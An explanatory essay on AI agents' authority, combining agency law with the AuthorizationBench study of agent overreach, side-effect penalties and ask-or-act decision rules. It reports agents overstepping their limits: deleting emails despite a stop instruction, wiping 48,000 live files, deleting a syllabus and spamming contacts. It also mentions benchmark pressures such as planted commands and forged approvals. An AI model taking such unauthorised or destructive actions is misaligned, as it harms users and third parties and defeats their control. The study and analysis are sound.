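Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country for the principal may buy petrol on her behalf, even though she never mentioned it. He may not buy a games console, because no reasonable person would think the delivery required one. Similarly, an auctioneer hired to sell goods may accept bids, because that is how auctioneers sell things.

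An agent's belief that it has permission does not count if it comes from a source other than the person it acts for, however sensible the belief seems. In another example from Open Casebook, someone buys coffee for another person because of a magazine article. Open Casebook concludes that the buyer probably lacked actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine. An AI agent is in the same position when it reads on a web page that people who cancel a meeting should offer their guests a voucher. The user didn't write the page, so it doesn't give the agent permission to offer one. OpenAI's rule that text from tools has no authority of its own leads to the same result.

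Under the Restatement, an agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction should follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to act loyally for the principal. This resembles the calculation with the two Sams, in which the agent used the user's habits where it had a record of them and general assumptions where it didn't.

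The principal can also narrow the agent's authority. According to Trans-Lex's *agent acting without or outside his authority*, a commentary on commercial law, an agent may do whatever is reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose unless there are clear signs that the authority is limited. Yue's instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", was a very clear sign. Without it, an agent asked to tidy an inbox could reasonably assume it was allowed to archive some messages.

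The harder cases are those in which a permitted act has a further effect. Open Casebook describes a photographer, Pat, who lets a business manager, Anne, endorse and deposit the cheques that publishers send. One cheque has a term on the back under which whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. The textbook leaves readers to decide whether Anne may give up Pat's claims. Under the rule on interpretation, she probably may not, because she understood that she could only endorse and deposit cheques. Agents that fill in web forms face the same problem when the button that books a room also accepts a cancellation fee, since permission to book the room at the stated price doesn't obviously cover the fee.

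The principal can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even during a task, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Yue's messages were clearly meant to revoke whatever permission the agent had inferred. Whether they reached the model in time depends on when the harness adds new messages to the prompt, so a user needs a way to stop the harness itself.

Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the agent is about to cancel the meeting with Sam and finds a new email in which Sam says she has flown in for it. The agent can no longer assume that the user wants the meeting cancelled, even though she hasn't withdrawn her request.

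The comparison with law fits AI agents imperfectly because the legal standard depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would know. A human assistant's knowledge changes slowly, but an AI agent can lose an instruction in the middle of a task without detecting the loss. If only the current prompt counted as the agent's knowledge, OpenClaw's deletions might look reasonable, because the instruction to wait was no longer in it. It would be fairer to Yue to treat the model and the harness as a single agent that received her instruction and failed to keep it, because the harness's developer, unlike the user, can change how it summarises conversations.

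### Writing to the guests in the user's name

A user who writes "let everyone know" expressly authorizes the agent to send a notice. The user also implicitly permits the small steps needed to send it, such as looking up the guests' addresses, naming the meeting and its date, and writing from the user's account.

They don't obviously cover anything else a polite message might contain. "Let's meet on Thursday instead" would commit the user to a date she never mentioned. An offer to pay for a client's wasted train ticket would spend her company's money.

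Such an offer could have consequences even though the user never authorised it. In agency law, an act beyond the agent's authority normally doesn't bind the principal. An exception, called apparent authority, applies when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. A client who receives the offer from the user's own address has good reason to believe the user authorised it. If courts applied the rule to software, they might find that the user created that belief by letting an agent write from her account.

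Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the user tells the agent on Monday to stop writing to clients, the clients won't know, and may reasonably rely on a message the agent wrongly sends on Tuesday. An agent that writes to outsiders therefore has more reason to keep to its instructions than one that only rearranges the user's own files. A short notice that the meeting is off would be enough for the request about Sam.

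### Cancelling a meeting that Sam organised

The user can't give the agent more authority over other people's affairs than she has herself. If Sam organised the meeting, the user can decline the invitation, so the agent may decline it for her.

Suppose Sam has given the user editing rights to Sam's calendar so that she can help with scheduling. An agent connected to her account could then delete a meeting for everyone. Whether it may do that depends on what Sam allowed the user to do, so her instructions to the agent can't settle it. The calendar program's access rules won't prevent a mistake either, because they let anyone with editing rights delete the meeting.

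Open Casebook gives a similar example. The members of a family own land together and authorise the head of the family to settle a lawsuit with a tenant who cuts timber on it. Open Casebook asks whether she may also transfer the land to the tenant, but gives no answer. The relatives presumably wanted to end the dispute and keep their land, so permission to settle would not cover the transfer. Similarly, an agent acting for one of two joint organisers can withdraw her from the meeting, but should not assume that it may cancel the meeting for both.

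People say "my meeting" about any meeting they attend, so the phrase is weak evidence that the user organised it. When Sam is the organiser, the most reasonable reading of the request is usually that the user won't come and wants Sam to know. Emailing all the guests that the meeting is off could be false, because it may go ahead without the user. If the user and Sam are the only attendees, though, declining has nearly the same effect as cancelling.

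### Turning 44 real cases into a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed what a user has allowed, which they call acting "out of authorization". They started from 44 real cases of this, drawn from social media and forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. In every case, neither the user nor the agent was malicious, and the source itself supported the judgement that the agent had gone too far.

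For each case, they wrote what they call an authorization contract, which has three parts:

- the user's instruction;
- the completion criteria, at least one of which the agent must meet to finish the task;
- the out-of-authorization actions, which are the specific things the user did not allow.

In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but is not authorized to post from the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but exceeded its authorization.

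Zhang and colleagues then created 242 variants of the 44 original tasks, for a total of 286 tasks. Some variants moved a task to a different setting, chosen from ten that included travel, finance and healthcare. Others changed either the amount of harm the forbidden action would do or the pressure on the agent to take it. Models wrote and checked most of the material, and a person approved the plan for each setting or harm variant. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks and judged nearly all of them well designed.

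The pressures fall into 14 types. Some come from the user's own instructions, which may be vague about where to stop, have two plausible readings or include an old order that no longer applies. Others come from the surroundings:

- An out-of-scope item looks urgent and sits right beside the work.
- The permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.
- Someone without authority makes a forbidden action sound reasonable or urgent.
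- The material is so long that the agent loses track of a limit it read early on, much as Yue believes happened with her inbox.

Only two types are malicious. In one, a document directly tells the agent to do something forbidden. In the other, a forged policy or approval makes a forbidden action look permitted.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents would hold back on their own, so the simulated environment never blocked forbidden actions. Before the main runs, they checked that each task could be completed both with and without overreach. They also let the runs continue after the agent had met a completion criterion, which allowed them to record anything it did afterwards.

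A second model played the user. It never volunteered a warning and replied only when the agent contacted it. It approved proposals that were within scope and refused forbidden ones.

The four models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the records, with access to the final files and logs. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it about overreach in 97 runs and about completion in all 100.

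### How often agents overreached

Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. Across configurations, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

| Model | Completed the task | Overreached, low effort | Overreached, high effort | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
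| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 30.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found almost no relationship between whether an agent completed its task and whether it stayed within its authorisation. Agents overreached in 19.1% of the 6,327 completed runs and in about a fifth of the 537 failed runs. GLM 5.3 completed tasks nearly as often as GPT-5.6 Sol but overreached much more.

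Gemini 3.8 Flash provided some of the clearest examples of an agent overreaching and still not producing a result. In one task, the user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the machine, searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and then ran out of steps.

The three harnesses had similar average overreach rates, from 18.1% to 19.7%, but a particular model's rate could differ between them. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

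Higher reasoning effort made no overall difference to the rate of overreach, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high. But the table shows that two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached less when it reasoned more, and Claude Sonnet 5 overreached more. Both differences were statistically significant, but only modestly. More reasoning could help an agent notice a limit, or it could help it find further things to do or reasons why an action is acceptable. The experiment doesn't establish what caused either change.

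### Harm and pressure

Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks to test whether agents hold back more when an action would do damage. Both tasks in a pair had the same setting and type of pressure, but the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as a loss of money or a leak of private data, in only one of them. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% of runs on the others.

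Overall, the agents were slightly more careful when harm was possible, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful. Each pair of tasks contributes 24 comparisons that resemble each other, so the 2,184 matched comparisons should not be treated as separate evidence. Doing so would give a misleading p-value of 0.002. Ji and colleagues had also found little difference in their experiment with vague instructions, where agents acted almost as often on shared or live systems as on contained ones.

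Harmless overreach accounted for 36.6% of all the overreach in the benchmark, and a safety test that checked only for damage would have missed it. One example is adding a reaction to the user's own proposed code change. The reaction hurts nobody, but it appears to colleagues as something the user did.

The result was clearer in a comparison of 87 other pairs, where agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious pressure (p = 0.002). All four models overreached more often under ordinary pressures, although the difference wasn't significant for GLM 5.3.

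Training may partly explain this, since developers have worked hard to make models ignore commands planted in documents. Such commands can also look suspicious, whereas an urgent message next to the one the user asked about doesn't look like an attack, and dealing with it can seem helpful. The comparison covers only the attacks Zhang and colleagues built, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

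### Asking the user

In 31.8% of runs, the agent asked the user at least one question before finishing the task. It overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. For every model, effort level and harness, overreach was less common in runs with a question. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and setting, the odds of overreach were still about 40% lower in those runs.

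Zhang and colleagues rightly describe the link between asking more and overreaching less as an association. Agents might well overreach less if developers made them ask more, since the simulated user refused every forbidden proposal.

The agents decided when to ask. An agent that notices it is close to a limit is more likely to ask and more likely to hold back, so noticing the limit could explain both. Some tasks may also have an obvious point at which to ask and a limit that is easy to keep to, and the adjustment didn't compare runs of the same task with each other.

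The agent asked at least one question in 313 of the runs with overreach. In 214 of these, it asked only after it had done something forbidden.

Asking more often doesn't guarantee less overreach. Claude Sonnet 5 asked before finishing in about 40% of runs at low effort and 51% at high effort, yet its overreach rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's questions increased by a similar amount while its overreach fell. At high effort, though, Sonnet still overreached much less in the runs where it asked.

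A better test would run the same tasks with and without the option to ask, assigned at random, and compare the rates. Even that would measure the effect of asking a very reliable user, because the simulated user was always available and refused forbidden proposals however the agent phrased them. A real person may be unavailable, or may approve five actions at once without noticing that one of them is forbidden.

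### Repeated runs and what the rate covers

Zhang and colleagues ran most tasks only once in each of the 24 configurations, so they ran 30 tasks three times in every configuration, giving 720 combinations of task and configuration. The agent completed the task without overreach in 75.7% of these runs, close to the 74.6% in the full benchmark. It did so all three times in 63.6% of the combinations and overreached at least once in 24.3%.

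If every combination had the same 75.7% chance of success on each attempt, only about 43% of them would have succeeded three times in a row. The actual figure is much higher, so the failures were concentrated in certain combinations, and an agent that overreaches on a task will probably do so again. Chance still played some part, so a user who has seen an agent handle a job properly once can be more confident about the next time, but not certain.

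According to Zhang and colleagues, a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them, but their study design doesn't support such a general claim. They built every task from a case in which an agent had already overreached, and each task includes a pressure to do so again. The rate is presumably lower for ordinary tasks such as cancelling meetings and looking up figures. The cases were also all public and in English, and people are more likely to post about something serious, such as an agent emptying an inbox, than about something minor, such as an agent archiving a newsletter.

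Other features of the benchmark could make the rate too low. The judge checked only for the actions listed in each contract, so it missed any other kind of overreach. Each run was limited to 35 steps and five minutes, which excludes the long sessions in which agents are most likely to lose track of instructions. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the overall rate, because the tasks being compared came from the same source and had the same limits.

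Reviewers can disagree about where permission ends, even with a written contract. In one task, the user asked the agent to send the dates of her shows to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket categories and a short memo. The human reviewer considered the additions overreach because the user had asked only for dates. Claude Opus 5.5 considered them useful context because the contract prohibited sending the full export of her records, which the agent had not done.

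## Which side effects are acceptable

An agent that has found the right meeting and has permission to cancel it can still change things the user wanted to keep. The user wants her other appointments to stay where they are, her files to remain on the disk and her relationship with the client to stay good. She wouldn't include these wishes in a request, and she couldn't list them all if she tried.

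John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of this difficulty in 1969 while describing actions in formal logic, and named it the frame problem. In one of their proofs, a person looks up a number in the telephone book and then calls it. The proof needed the extra assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. This method can require one such assumption for every pair of an action and a fact, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require 100,000 assumptions, nearly all stating that the action leaves the fact unchanged.

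Logicians later found compact ways to state that an action changes only what its description mentions. This works in a formal model, but a real command can have effects that its description leaves out. An agent therefore has to predict what its action will change and judge which of those changes the user would mind.

### Sorting side effects

Four questions help with the judgement:

- Does the task need this change?
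- Can someone undo it, and how much work would that be?
- Does it reach other people?
- Would the user have accepted it if the agent had mentioned it first?

The most important question is whether the user would accept the side effect. She usually will if the task needs it, she can reverse it and it affects only her. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) uses a narrower test for agents that operate a computer. It counts unintended behaviour as harmful if it has unauthorised or damaging consequences, such as exposing private information, corrupting data or disrupting a service. It puts merely irrelevant actions, such as opening an unrelated program, in a separate category.

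Cancelling the meeting with Sam may also release the room. Most users would accept this, because the meeting no longer needs the room, other people could use it, and the agent can book it again if nobody else has. But a user would object if she had waited weeks for the only room with video equipment and planned to see someone else there at the same hour. The agent may find a sign of this in her calendar or email. If the booking system allows it, the agent could also hold the room for an hour while it tells her, which would be only a small inconvenience to her colleagues.

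The notice to a client is harder to undo because the agent can't unsend an email. It also reaches someone outside the company. But if the client is one of the guests, the task needs the notice. Without it, he might travel to a meeting that isn't happening, and nobody can undo that either. The user is more likely to object if the agent sends one email with all the guests in the address line, because the client then sees everyone else's address, perhaps including another client's. The agent can avoid this by sending separate emails.

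Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to hold back, but it makes repeated mistakes much worse. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw to compile a daily news digest and then gave the agent access to his iMessage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed other contacts. Boyd could forgive the messages sent to him, but he couldn't forgive the rest on the other recipients' behalf.

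### Putting a price on change

Before language models could act as agents, researchers hoped to avoid listing unwanted side effects by penalising change in general. A standard example came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016. A robot has to move a box across a room, and the quickest route knocks over a vase. Its designer rewarded it for moving the box and never thought to mention the vase. A penalty for change would cover the vase without naming it:

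score = task reward − λ × distance(outcome, baseline)

The weight λ sets how much the agent should give up to avoid changing things. The agent breaks the vase if λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. The baseline, which is the state of the world that the agent's result is compared with, is difficult to choose.

For example, an agent editing a shared team calendar earns 1 point when it deletes the meeting with Sam, λ is 0.1, and the distance is the number of calendar entries that differ from the baseline. While the agent is working, a colleague adds an entry for a dentist's appointment.

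| Baseline | Cancel the meeting | Cancel it and delete the colleague's entry | Cancel it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Doing nothing throughout | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Doing nothing at each step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the colleague's new entry counts against the agent, so the agent scores better by deleting it, which researchers call interference. The second baseline is the calendar as it would have been if the agent had never acted. That calendar includes the colleague's entry, so the agent leaves the entry alone. But it also includes the meeting, so the agent scores best by cancelling the meeting, collecting the reward, and then putting the meeting back, which is called offsetting.

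The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which gives the right answer here. It fails when the agent should clean up after itself. If the agent made the guest list public to look up an address, making it private again would count as another change and add another 0.1 to the penalty, so the agent would leave the list public.

Counting entries is also a crude measure, because it treats a deletion the user can reverse like one she can't. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a better one, relative reachability, in 2018. For every possible state of the world, it compares how easily the agent could reach that state now with how easily it could have done so from the baseline, and averages the losses:

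distance = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(outcome, s), 0)

R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps from x to s and γ is a little below 1. This example uses γ = 0.9 and only the state in which the meeting is on the calendar. Reaching that state from the baseline takes no steps, so R is 1. If the agent deletes a single date, restoring it from the trash takes one step, so R is 0.9. If the agent deletes "this and following" and rebuilding the series takes 20 steps, R is 0.12. R therefore falls by 0.1 after the first deletion and by 0.88 after the second, almost nine times as much.

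Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued goal i from then on. The goals can be chosen at random, because breaking things tends to affect many goals at once. The penalty covers gains in Qᵢ as well as losses, so an agent that picked up an access token from an unrelated file, as the one at PocketOS did, would be penalized for the power it gained even before it deleted anything.

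Both teams tested their ideas in simulated worlds a few squares wide. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a person, and the starting-state baseline gave the agent an incentive to take the dish away before the person could eat it. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Under the baseline of doing nothing throughout, it gained by putting the vase back on the belt after the rescue. Combining relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline avoided both problems. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues applied their penalty to SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. Even with a single random goal, the penalty reduced side effects while the agent still did its task.

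There is no public sign that any language-model agent released in 2025 or 2026 uses either measure. Unlike a simulated grid, an office computer has too many states to list and no clear way to do nothing. The penalties also don't account for what people want. An email can't be undone, so the penalty for sending a client the notice the user asked for would be about as large as the penalty for sending the same client an insult. OpenAI's Model Spec keeps the preference for small, reversible changes but leaves the model to judge how much weight to give it.

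### What a stated goal leaves open

*When Convenience Becomes Risk*, by Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026), studies agents that can change the computer they run on. Users rarely mention how the agent may reach their goal, which protections must stay in place, whether a change may outlast the session (persistence) or who else may gain access (exposure). The agent fills in these details when it makes a plan, so it can choose a harmful plan for a harmless goal even without an attacker.

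Lu and colleagues sort the risky ways of filling the gaps into six patterns, which can overlap.

| Pattern | What the request left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding privileges | How much power the agent may use | Running commands as administrator |
| Reading too widely | Which files and keys are relevant | Searching unrelated projects for settings |
| Making lasting changes | Whether changes may outlive the session | Editing start-up files |
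| Increasing exposure | Who may reach the system | Opening the firewall |
| Adding untrusted software | Which sources to trust | Downloading an unknown script |
| Repairing destructively | What the user would sacrifice for a repair | Overwriting settings to stop a crash |

Three requests illustrate the patterns: "Get this project running on my machine", "Make this app accessible to collaborators" and "Fix the deployment so it stops crashing". An agent could fulfill each with a cautious plan or a riskier one. For the first, it could install the software the project needs in a separate folder, or install it for the whole system and change the settings that load whenever the user opens a command line.

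To see which approach an agent tends to take, Lu and colleagues ran OpenClaw in a container that shared some folders with the host machine. They first asked it to plan such tasks without carrying them out. They then repeated this with a small project in a named folder to see whether specifying a location would lead to smaller plans.

When the request named a folder and the goal was repairs, the agent tended to choose a separate environment inside the project. When the goal was access for collaborators, it still planned to publish the code, set up a shared deployment and hand out access, even with the folder named. Without a named folder, repeated runs of the same request produced plans for shared hosting, encrypted connections and user accounts.

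This is suggestive evidence from one deployment. Lu and colleagues report no rates, and the agent mostly wrote plans, so we don't know how often it would have asked before acting. The plans for collaborators were much bigger than the request, but encryption and user accounts are also protections, so these plans were safer than the riskier one in the illustration, which opens the app to the internet and turns off its login. The finding about folders is still useful because it implies that naming a place limits side effects only when the agent can achieve the goal there, and an agent can't "let everyone know" from inside the user's own calendar.

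Lu and colleagues recommend letting users state limits, even rough ones, separately from the goal, for example by choosing whether changes may persist. They also want agents to show the few risky steps in a plan with a reason for each, keep a record of why they chose the plan, and run where a bad plan can do little damage.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted most of a live project on a Windows computer. The agent had been repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data, and most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One of the jobs was to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project used for testing. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed:

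1. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place.
2. It wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.
3. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder in Windows, but it leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk.
4. The script left the junctions themselves alone but went through them and deleted the files on the other side, which belonged to the live project.
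5. After 103 seconds, the script's log showed 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror and the other 48,218 were, by the developer's count, live files.
6. The agent told the developer to stop and read, because it had broken something. The script had already finished.

The deletions also damaged the folder where Git, the version-control program, kept the project's history. The developer admitted having no current copy on another server. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that all of this rests on the developer's own account, a Reddit post that has since been deleted. Nobody has confirmed the scale of the loss.

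Deleting the old mirror was reasonable because the developer wanted a new one and the old one had no further use. If the script had worked as the agent expected, the only side effect would have been the loss of 7,332 files that nobody needed. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Antipov doesn't mention this instruction, but if the developer gave it, the agent may well have believed it was complying.

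The agent could have avoided the loss without knowing about the junctions. It could have renamed the old mirror and built the new one beside it, which would have moved the junctions without touching the live files, and the developer could have deleted the old folder later. Checking the folder for junctions before deleting anything would also have worked, but the agent would have had to think of junctions first.

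### A syllabus lost over lunch

In November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude admitting that it had deleted files and had not restored them. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that he lost his final syllabus for the autumn term and his constitutional law notes from 2023.

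Claude had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485, but hadn't made the corrections. It suggested looking in Dropbox, where Baude recovered everything. He published the story as a warning to other users.

Updating page numbers doesn't require deleting a document, and the syllabus wasn't part of the task. The deletion therefore fails the first of the four questions, so there is no need to ask how Baude would have felt about it. This case is clearer than the mirror case, where the task did require a deletion.

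The cause is less clear. According to Cross, the public accounts don't identify the model or explain how it had access to the files. Claude might have written a command that deleted more than it expected, or it might have mistaken the files for leftovers that Baude no longer wanted. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude blamed its "own carelessness", which would fit either explanation.

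### Wrong forecasts and wrong judgements

The two explanations call for different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would have gone ahead if it had known the result. The agent with the mirror almost certainly wouldn't have. It meant to delete a copy, wrongly predicted what the script would reach, and raised the alarm when it saw the log.

In the invented story of Emily's mailbox, the agent deleted exactly the emails it meant to delete, but it wrongly assumed that she would be happy for it to decide. It could have avoided this mistake by knowing more about her wishes, or by only giving her the suggestions she asked for. More information about how the mailbox worked would not have helped.

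*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) offers some evidence on how common wrong forecasts are. Its system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds a reported agent incident offline and creates a control version that lacks only the suspected cause. For the deleted mirror, a control might be the same folder without junctions. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents based on five current models made the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and they rarely did harm in the control versions.

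In most of the incidents that did real harm, there was no attacker, and the agent was doing its job but missed an ordinary hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, which suggests that they would often have avoided the damage if they had foreseen it. But the agent could also infer from such a warning that somebody cares about the outcome, so the warning could be improving its judgement as well as its forecast. Whoever writes the warning also has to know about the hazard, and the developer with the mirror apparently didn't. The rates come from tasks on which an agent had already failed, so they should be higher than in everyday work.

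*SEAM* (2026) points towards judgement instead. It tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies, drug interactions and risks to children, that they can spot only by combining two harmless facts. For instance, one screen might show a lunch order with peanuts and another a guest's peanut allergy. According to the paper's full title, agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". If they do know, better forecasts won't be enough to prevent the harm. The weak effect of blast radius in the experiment by Ji and colleagues is also consistent with a problem of judgement.

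Both kinds of mistake evidently occur, and a single incident can involve both. An agent that runs a command when unsure of its effects has predicted those effects poorly and also misjudged how much risk the user would accept.

### Previews, undo and backups

Better forecasts can prevent any kind of harm, including an email to the wrong person. But they depend on the agent's understanding of the system, which is what failed with the junctions, and an agent that doesn't know it is missing something has no reason to slow down.

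A preview, or dry run, lists the changes before they happen. It works well against wrong judgements, because the user can see that the agent plans to delete her syllabus and stop it. It catches wrong forecasts less reliably. A dry run of the cleanup script would have listed 55,550 files, more than seven times as many as the mirror held. But Windows shows files behind a junction as if they were inside the folder, so each line might have looked correct. The total would have looked odd only to someone who knew roughly how many files to expect. A preview also doesn't help when nobody is there to read it, as when Baude was at lunch.

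Undo and backups don't require anyone to foresee the mistake. Dropbox saved Baude's files without any information about what Claude was doing, because it keeps its own copies of earlier versions. Cross concludes that the means of recovery should be out of the agent's reach. The developer with the mirror had a full history of the project, but it was in a folder that the script could delete. Tom's Hardware reports that PocketOS's hosting company kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both.

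Working on a copy is also often good advice, but it protects the original only if the two are separate. In this case, 614 links led from the mirrored copy into the live project. A sandbox could have blocked the script from the live folder, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

Recovery also depends on somebody noticing the damage before the chance to undo it expires, which was easy for Baude because his agent admitted what it had done. Backups can't take back a message that somebody has read or a password that has leaked. Only prevention helps in these cases, though some email programs hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it.

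An agent can still do the irreversible step last. For the meeting with Sam, it could delete the event without sending notices, check that only tomorrow's meeting is gone from the calendar, and then write to the guests. If it deleted the whole series by mistake, it can try to restore the events before telling anyone the meeting is off.

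## When to act, ask or stop

The earlier calculation left the agent 90% sure that "my meeting with Sam" meant the colleague's meeting. Whether that is enough to act without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains how to weigh the two for LookOut, a program that also dealt with meetings.

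### A rule from a calendar assistant

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and averages the outcomes of each option by their probabilities:

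- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- asking: p × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(ask, unwanted)
- doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Acting is the best option if the user wants help and the worst if she doesn't, and asking usually falls in between. This produces two thresholds for p, the probability that she wants help. LookOut did nothing when p was below the lower threshold, asked when p was between the two, and acted when p was above the higher one. Users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

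An agent that has received a request already knows that the user wants something done, so p can stand for the chance that its best reading is right. Let a correct action cost nothing, a wrong one cost L, and a question cost c whichever reading is right. If the answer always settles the matter, acting costs (1 − p) × L on average and asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

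Suppose cancelling the wrong meeting would waste 60 minutes for the people involved, and answering the agent's question takes the user two minutes. The table compares this case with drafting an email that the user can throw away.

| | Wrong cancellation | Bad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the reading is wrong (L) | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Average loss from acting at p = 0.90 | 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
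| Cost of a question (c) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Ask if p is below | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Better choice | Ask | Act |

The agent has to estimate L, but a rough estimate is often enough. At p = 0.90 and c = 2, the two options break even when L is 20 minutes, so the agent only needs to judge whether a mistake would waste more or less time than that.

A single confidence threshold doesn't suit every task, because 90% confidence is plenty for a draft but too little for a notice to a client. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that used such thresholds with agents that weighed the expected benefit of a question against the effort it required. They tested the agents on medical diagnosis, flight booking, online shopping and the game 20 Questions. The agents that weighed benefit against effort matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative, by up to 1.36 points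 on the study's utility scale when questions required a lot of effort.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes the agent is calibrated, so that readings it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If it gives 98% confidence to readings that are right only 90% of the time, it will calculate an average loss of 1.2 minutes and cancel the meeting without asking, although the true average loss is 6 minutes.

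Models do seem to be overconfident in this way. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had GPT-5.1 state its confidence at every step of shopping, household and website tasks, then compared its confidence at the last step with its success rate. The average gap (the expected calibration error) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the tasks and the method, and confidence was consistently too high. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the question, because the model rated whether its next action would help, while the score depended on the whole task. But even the smallest gap would badly mislead an agent using the rule. An agent that claimed 98% confidence and was right 74% of the time would lose almost 16 minutes on average by acting.

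The answer may also fail to settle the matter. A user who reads "Shall I cancel your 10 o'clock with Sam?" on her phone might say yes while thinking of the other Sam. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember users' preferences, analyses a question with a fixed cost and an answer that is sometimes wrong. If ε is the chance of a wrong answer and the agent simply follows what the user says, it should ask when

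(1 − p) × L > c + ε × L.

If one answer in 20 is wrong, asking about the meeting loses 5 minutes on average, slightly less than the 6 minutes lost by acting without asking. If one in ten is wrong, the answer is no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so asking is pointless even if it takes no time.

Some answers are reliable but useless because they wouldn't change what the agent does. The agent shouldn't ask why the user wants to cancel a meeting if it would cancel the same meeting and send the same notice for any reason. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the usefulness of questions on planning tasks in which a person knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. A program that solves each task exactly calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so people don't have to estimate whether a question was worthwhile.

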